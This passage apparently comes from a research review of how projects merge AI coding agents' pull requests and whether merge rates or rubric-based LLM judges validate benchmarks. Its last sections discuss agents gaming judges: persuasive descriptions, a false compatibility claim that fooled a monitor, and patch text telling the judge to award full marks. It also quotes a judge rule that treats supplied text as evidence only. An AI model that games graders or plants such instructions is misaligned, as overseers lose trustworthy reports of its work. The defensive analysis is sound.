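*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests marked as generated with Claude Code with 567 human ones by the same developers in the same 157 repositories. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. This 7-point gap is much smaller than the 24-point gap between Claude Code and humans in Li and colleagues' data. The samples differ in other ways, but part of the larger gap probably comes from who uses the agent and on which projects.

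The choice of projects can reverse a comparison between agents and humans. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers changes to files that configure servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the agent pull requests whose submitters hadn't disclosed the agent, and 78.9% of the human ones. But within the same repository, the merge rate for these undisclosed agent pull requests was 4.0 percentage points below the human rate. Agents must therefore have been used more in repositories that merge most of what they receive. When the submitter disclosed the agent, the merge rate was 10.4 points below the human rate in the same repository. Reviewers may distrust labelled work, or the people who disclose agents may submit different changes.

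### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers can close a pull request without giving a reason, and they often do. Watanabe and colleagues found no stated reason for 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. In 11 cases the team had chosen another solution, and in five the submitter had only wanted to trigger the project's automatic checks. Only four rejections were for technical faults such as a bug or a poor design. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that rejections mostly reflect the project's circumstances rather than flaws in the code, but the 59 unexplained cases could easily change that result.

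*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual study of 717 pull requests, attributes a higher share of rejections, 35.7%, to clear failures by the agent. Another 33.1% of rejections had no visible reason. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of a bad patch, and a model trained to predict rejections would partly learn how a project manages its work.

### What happens after a merge

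If reviewers miss a problem, the project may later revert the change (undo it) or repair it. Reverts and repairs are imperfect measures of missed defects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that they can also result from a redesign. Counting reverts misses faults that the project repairs without reverting the change, and neither measure includes faults that nobody notices. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but the modifications to agents' code were more often corrections.

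The most detailed record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

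He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%, which means the share of pull requests not merged rose from 9% to 15%. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, they found that AI-authored ones were merged about as often as the others. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, but total output grew faster, so reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests.

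Meanwhile, review became less thorough. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The 85% merge rate at the end therefore reflects a different standard from the 91% at the start. He et al. interpret the stable revert rate as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but acknowledge that it can miss defects and hard-to-maintain code.

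AI caused only part of the doubling. After adjusting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues' preferred estimate is a 46% increase for a developer at April 2026 levels of use. They consider this estimate uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. Other firms may gain less, since this company had unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories.

### Why merge rates cannot validate a benchmark

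If agents score 80% on a benchmark and projects merge 80% of their pull requests, the agreement may be a coincidence. A benchmark grades every patch the agent produces. In a live project, a developer can run an agent ten times, discard five bad patches and submit the other five. If the project merges four of them, the merge rate is 80%, although only 40% of the agent's patches were good enough to merge.

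This selection probably differs between agents. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers assign an issue to Copilot, which then writes the patch and opens the pull request itself. Developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, so they may have more chance to discard failed attempts privately. Copilot's merge rate could be low partly because more of its failures are public.

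The submitter and whoever decides whether to merge are also often close colleagues or the same person. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied 11,867 agent pull requests in 317 repositories. Owners or members of the project launched at least 43.8% of them, while people with no formal link to the project launched only 3.7%. In AIDev's subset of 33,596 agent pull requests, projects merged 57.7% of the accepted ones within six minutes. A maintainer who watched the agent work may have checked the patch before submitting it, but six minutes is too short for much independent review. Russo also found that rejection rates vary more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for human ones.

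People also revise agents' patches before merging them. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests contained commits after the first. The figure for human pull requests was similar (41.5%), so revision isn't a sign of unusually bad work. But the merged code may include a person's fixes to a patch that would have failed a benchmark's tests.

The mix of tasks matters as well. Pinna and colleagues found acceptance rates of 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for new features. Suppose a stronger agent receives mostly hard changes, such as rewriting the parser behind `parse_duration`, and a weaker one mostly easy changes, such as correcting its documentation:

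| Agent | Easy changes merged | Hard changes merged | All changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 |
| Weaker | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 |

The weaker agent has the higher overall merge rate, although its rate is lower for both easy and hard changes. If each agent had received 50 of each, the stronger one's rate would be about 78% and the weaker one's 65%.

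In Pinna and colleagues' data, Codex has a much higher overall acceptance rate than Devin, but Devin does better on pull requests that add or change tests (64.7% compared with 59.6%). Comparing pull requests of the same type doesn't fully account for differences in difficulty, since one bug can be far harder to fix than another. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that developers may give Codex simpler and better-defined tasks, which would help explain why projects merge its work so quickly.

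Agents work mainly on new features and bug fixes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that these make up 43% and 24% of the pull requests in the AIDev subset, while documentation accounts for 12%. These labels don't measure difficulty, however. Li and colleagues found that agents' changes altered the structure of the code less often than human changes did, which suggests that many of the features and fixes were fairly simple.

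*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, found that a repository's earlier merge rate and the track record improved predictions of whether a patch would be merged more than any group of facts about the patch's content. Most of the tests merged with these patches also pass on the unpatched code. Such a test couldn't show that a patch had fixed a bug like the one in `parse_duration`. A speed improvement should leave the code's results unchanged, so a test of those results should pass both before and after the patch, but it doesn't show that the code became faster.

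### Do better benchmark scores lead to more merges?

A more useful check would compare how several models rank on a benchmark with how they rank by live merge rate, after adjusting for task, project and submitter. No published study appears to have done this. Li and colleagues contrast the agents' acceptance rates with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but those scores come from the best systems on the leaderboard, and the paper doesn't compare rankings.

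AIDev would make such a comparison difficult because it identifies the product that opened each pull request, and the model behind a product can change. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's acceptance rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points a week over 32 weeks. They couldn't tell whether the model had improved, users had learned to work with it, or the tasks had changed.

He and colleagues had the same difficulty inside one company. They looked for jumps in output after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the company's records didn't show which model each developer used. As a check, they tested a made-up release date in August 2025 and found a jump as large as those for the real releases. They therefore couldn't separate the apparent effects from the general rise in AI use.

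A company could settle the question by randomly assigning models to incoming issues, submitting every patch and hiding the model's name from reviewers. METR's staged review comes closest to this.

### Benchmarks graded by rubrics and model reviewers

Some newer benchmarks are meant to predict a reviewer's decision without waiting for it. They grade patches with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good patch should meet, and a language model usually does the grading. The benchmarks differ mainly in what their builders use to check the model's grades.

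Lu and colleagues had maintainers write FrontierCode's criteria, calibrated the grading, and tested it against deliberate attempts to exploit it. Tech Stackups' *FrontierCode*, a news summary, reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, but that comparison predates the revised version of Pro. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary, objects that adding reviewers makes a subjective judgement more consistent but not objective. This is fair, but consistency still matters, because METR's maintainers often rejected patches that their own projects had merged.

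PACE-Bench, from *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), starts from companies' product requirements. Experts check the acceptance criteria before any agent is tested. The researchers then measure how well the judge agrees with experts and whether it gives the same verdict when it regrades the same work. Experts can confirm that a patch meets the requirements, but a maintainer might still not want the code.

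*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) checks its criteria against the hidden tests and the reference patch. A criterion counts as valid if its reason for accepting or rejecting a patch agrees with them, and as spurious if it demands something unnecessary. This check can find bad criteria, but any gap in the tests is also a gap in the check. If neither the tests nor the reference patch follows a project's current conventions, the check won't reveal that.

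*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same approach for a more demanding purpose. An agent explores the repository as it was before the change and writes weighted criteria, which a judge applies without running code. The earlier work used such scores to choose the best of 16 patches for one task, so only their order mattered. In this paper, a score has to mean the same thing across tasks and models. A judge that always gives ten points too many would still choose the right patch, but it would overstate the agent's ability.

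### Whether an agent could learn to please the reviewer

If a developer trains an agent on a judge's scores, the agent will learn to do whatever raises them, including things that don't improve the code. It might describe its patch persuasively or add comments claiming that the patch handles every case. In *ImpossibleBench*, a monitor accepted an agent's false claim of backward compatibility even though nobody had trained the agent to persuade it. Agents already write long descriptions. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, the median description was 355 words for Claude Code pull requests and 56 for human ones.

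A patch could also contain text addressed to the judge, such as an instruction to award full marks. To guard against this, the prompt in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) instructs the judge to treat all supplied code and text as evidence and never as instructions. It also requires evidence for the patch author's claims. The judge scores clarity, design and fit with the repository from 0 to 2, where 0 means a fault serious enough to block a merge and 1 means mergeable. The judge has no tools, so it can't run the code. If the incomplete fix for `parse_duration` came with a comment saying that it supports days, such a judge could find the missing `d` only by reading the code, not by calling the function on "1d2h".

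FrontierCode's builders had Cognition's own agent, Devin, invent ways to game the rubric in advance, according to The Context. This can remove the exploits Devin finds, but an agent trained against the rubric for thousands of attempts may find others. Combining the rubric with tests also helps, because a persuasive comment doesn't change what the code returns.

Training on real merge decisions wouldn't fully avoid the problem, because models already do much of the reviewing. In the repositories studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.6% of the agent pull requests with a recorded review had reviews only from other agents, and 8.1% only from humans. Li and colleagues found that GitHub's Copilot reviewer wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. An agent trained to get its work merged could therefore learn what a related model approves. To detect this,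 a developer could have maintainers review a random sample of patches from before and after training, without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's scores rose and the maintainers' acceptance rate didn't, the agent would have learned to please the judge.
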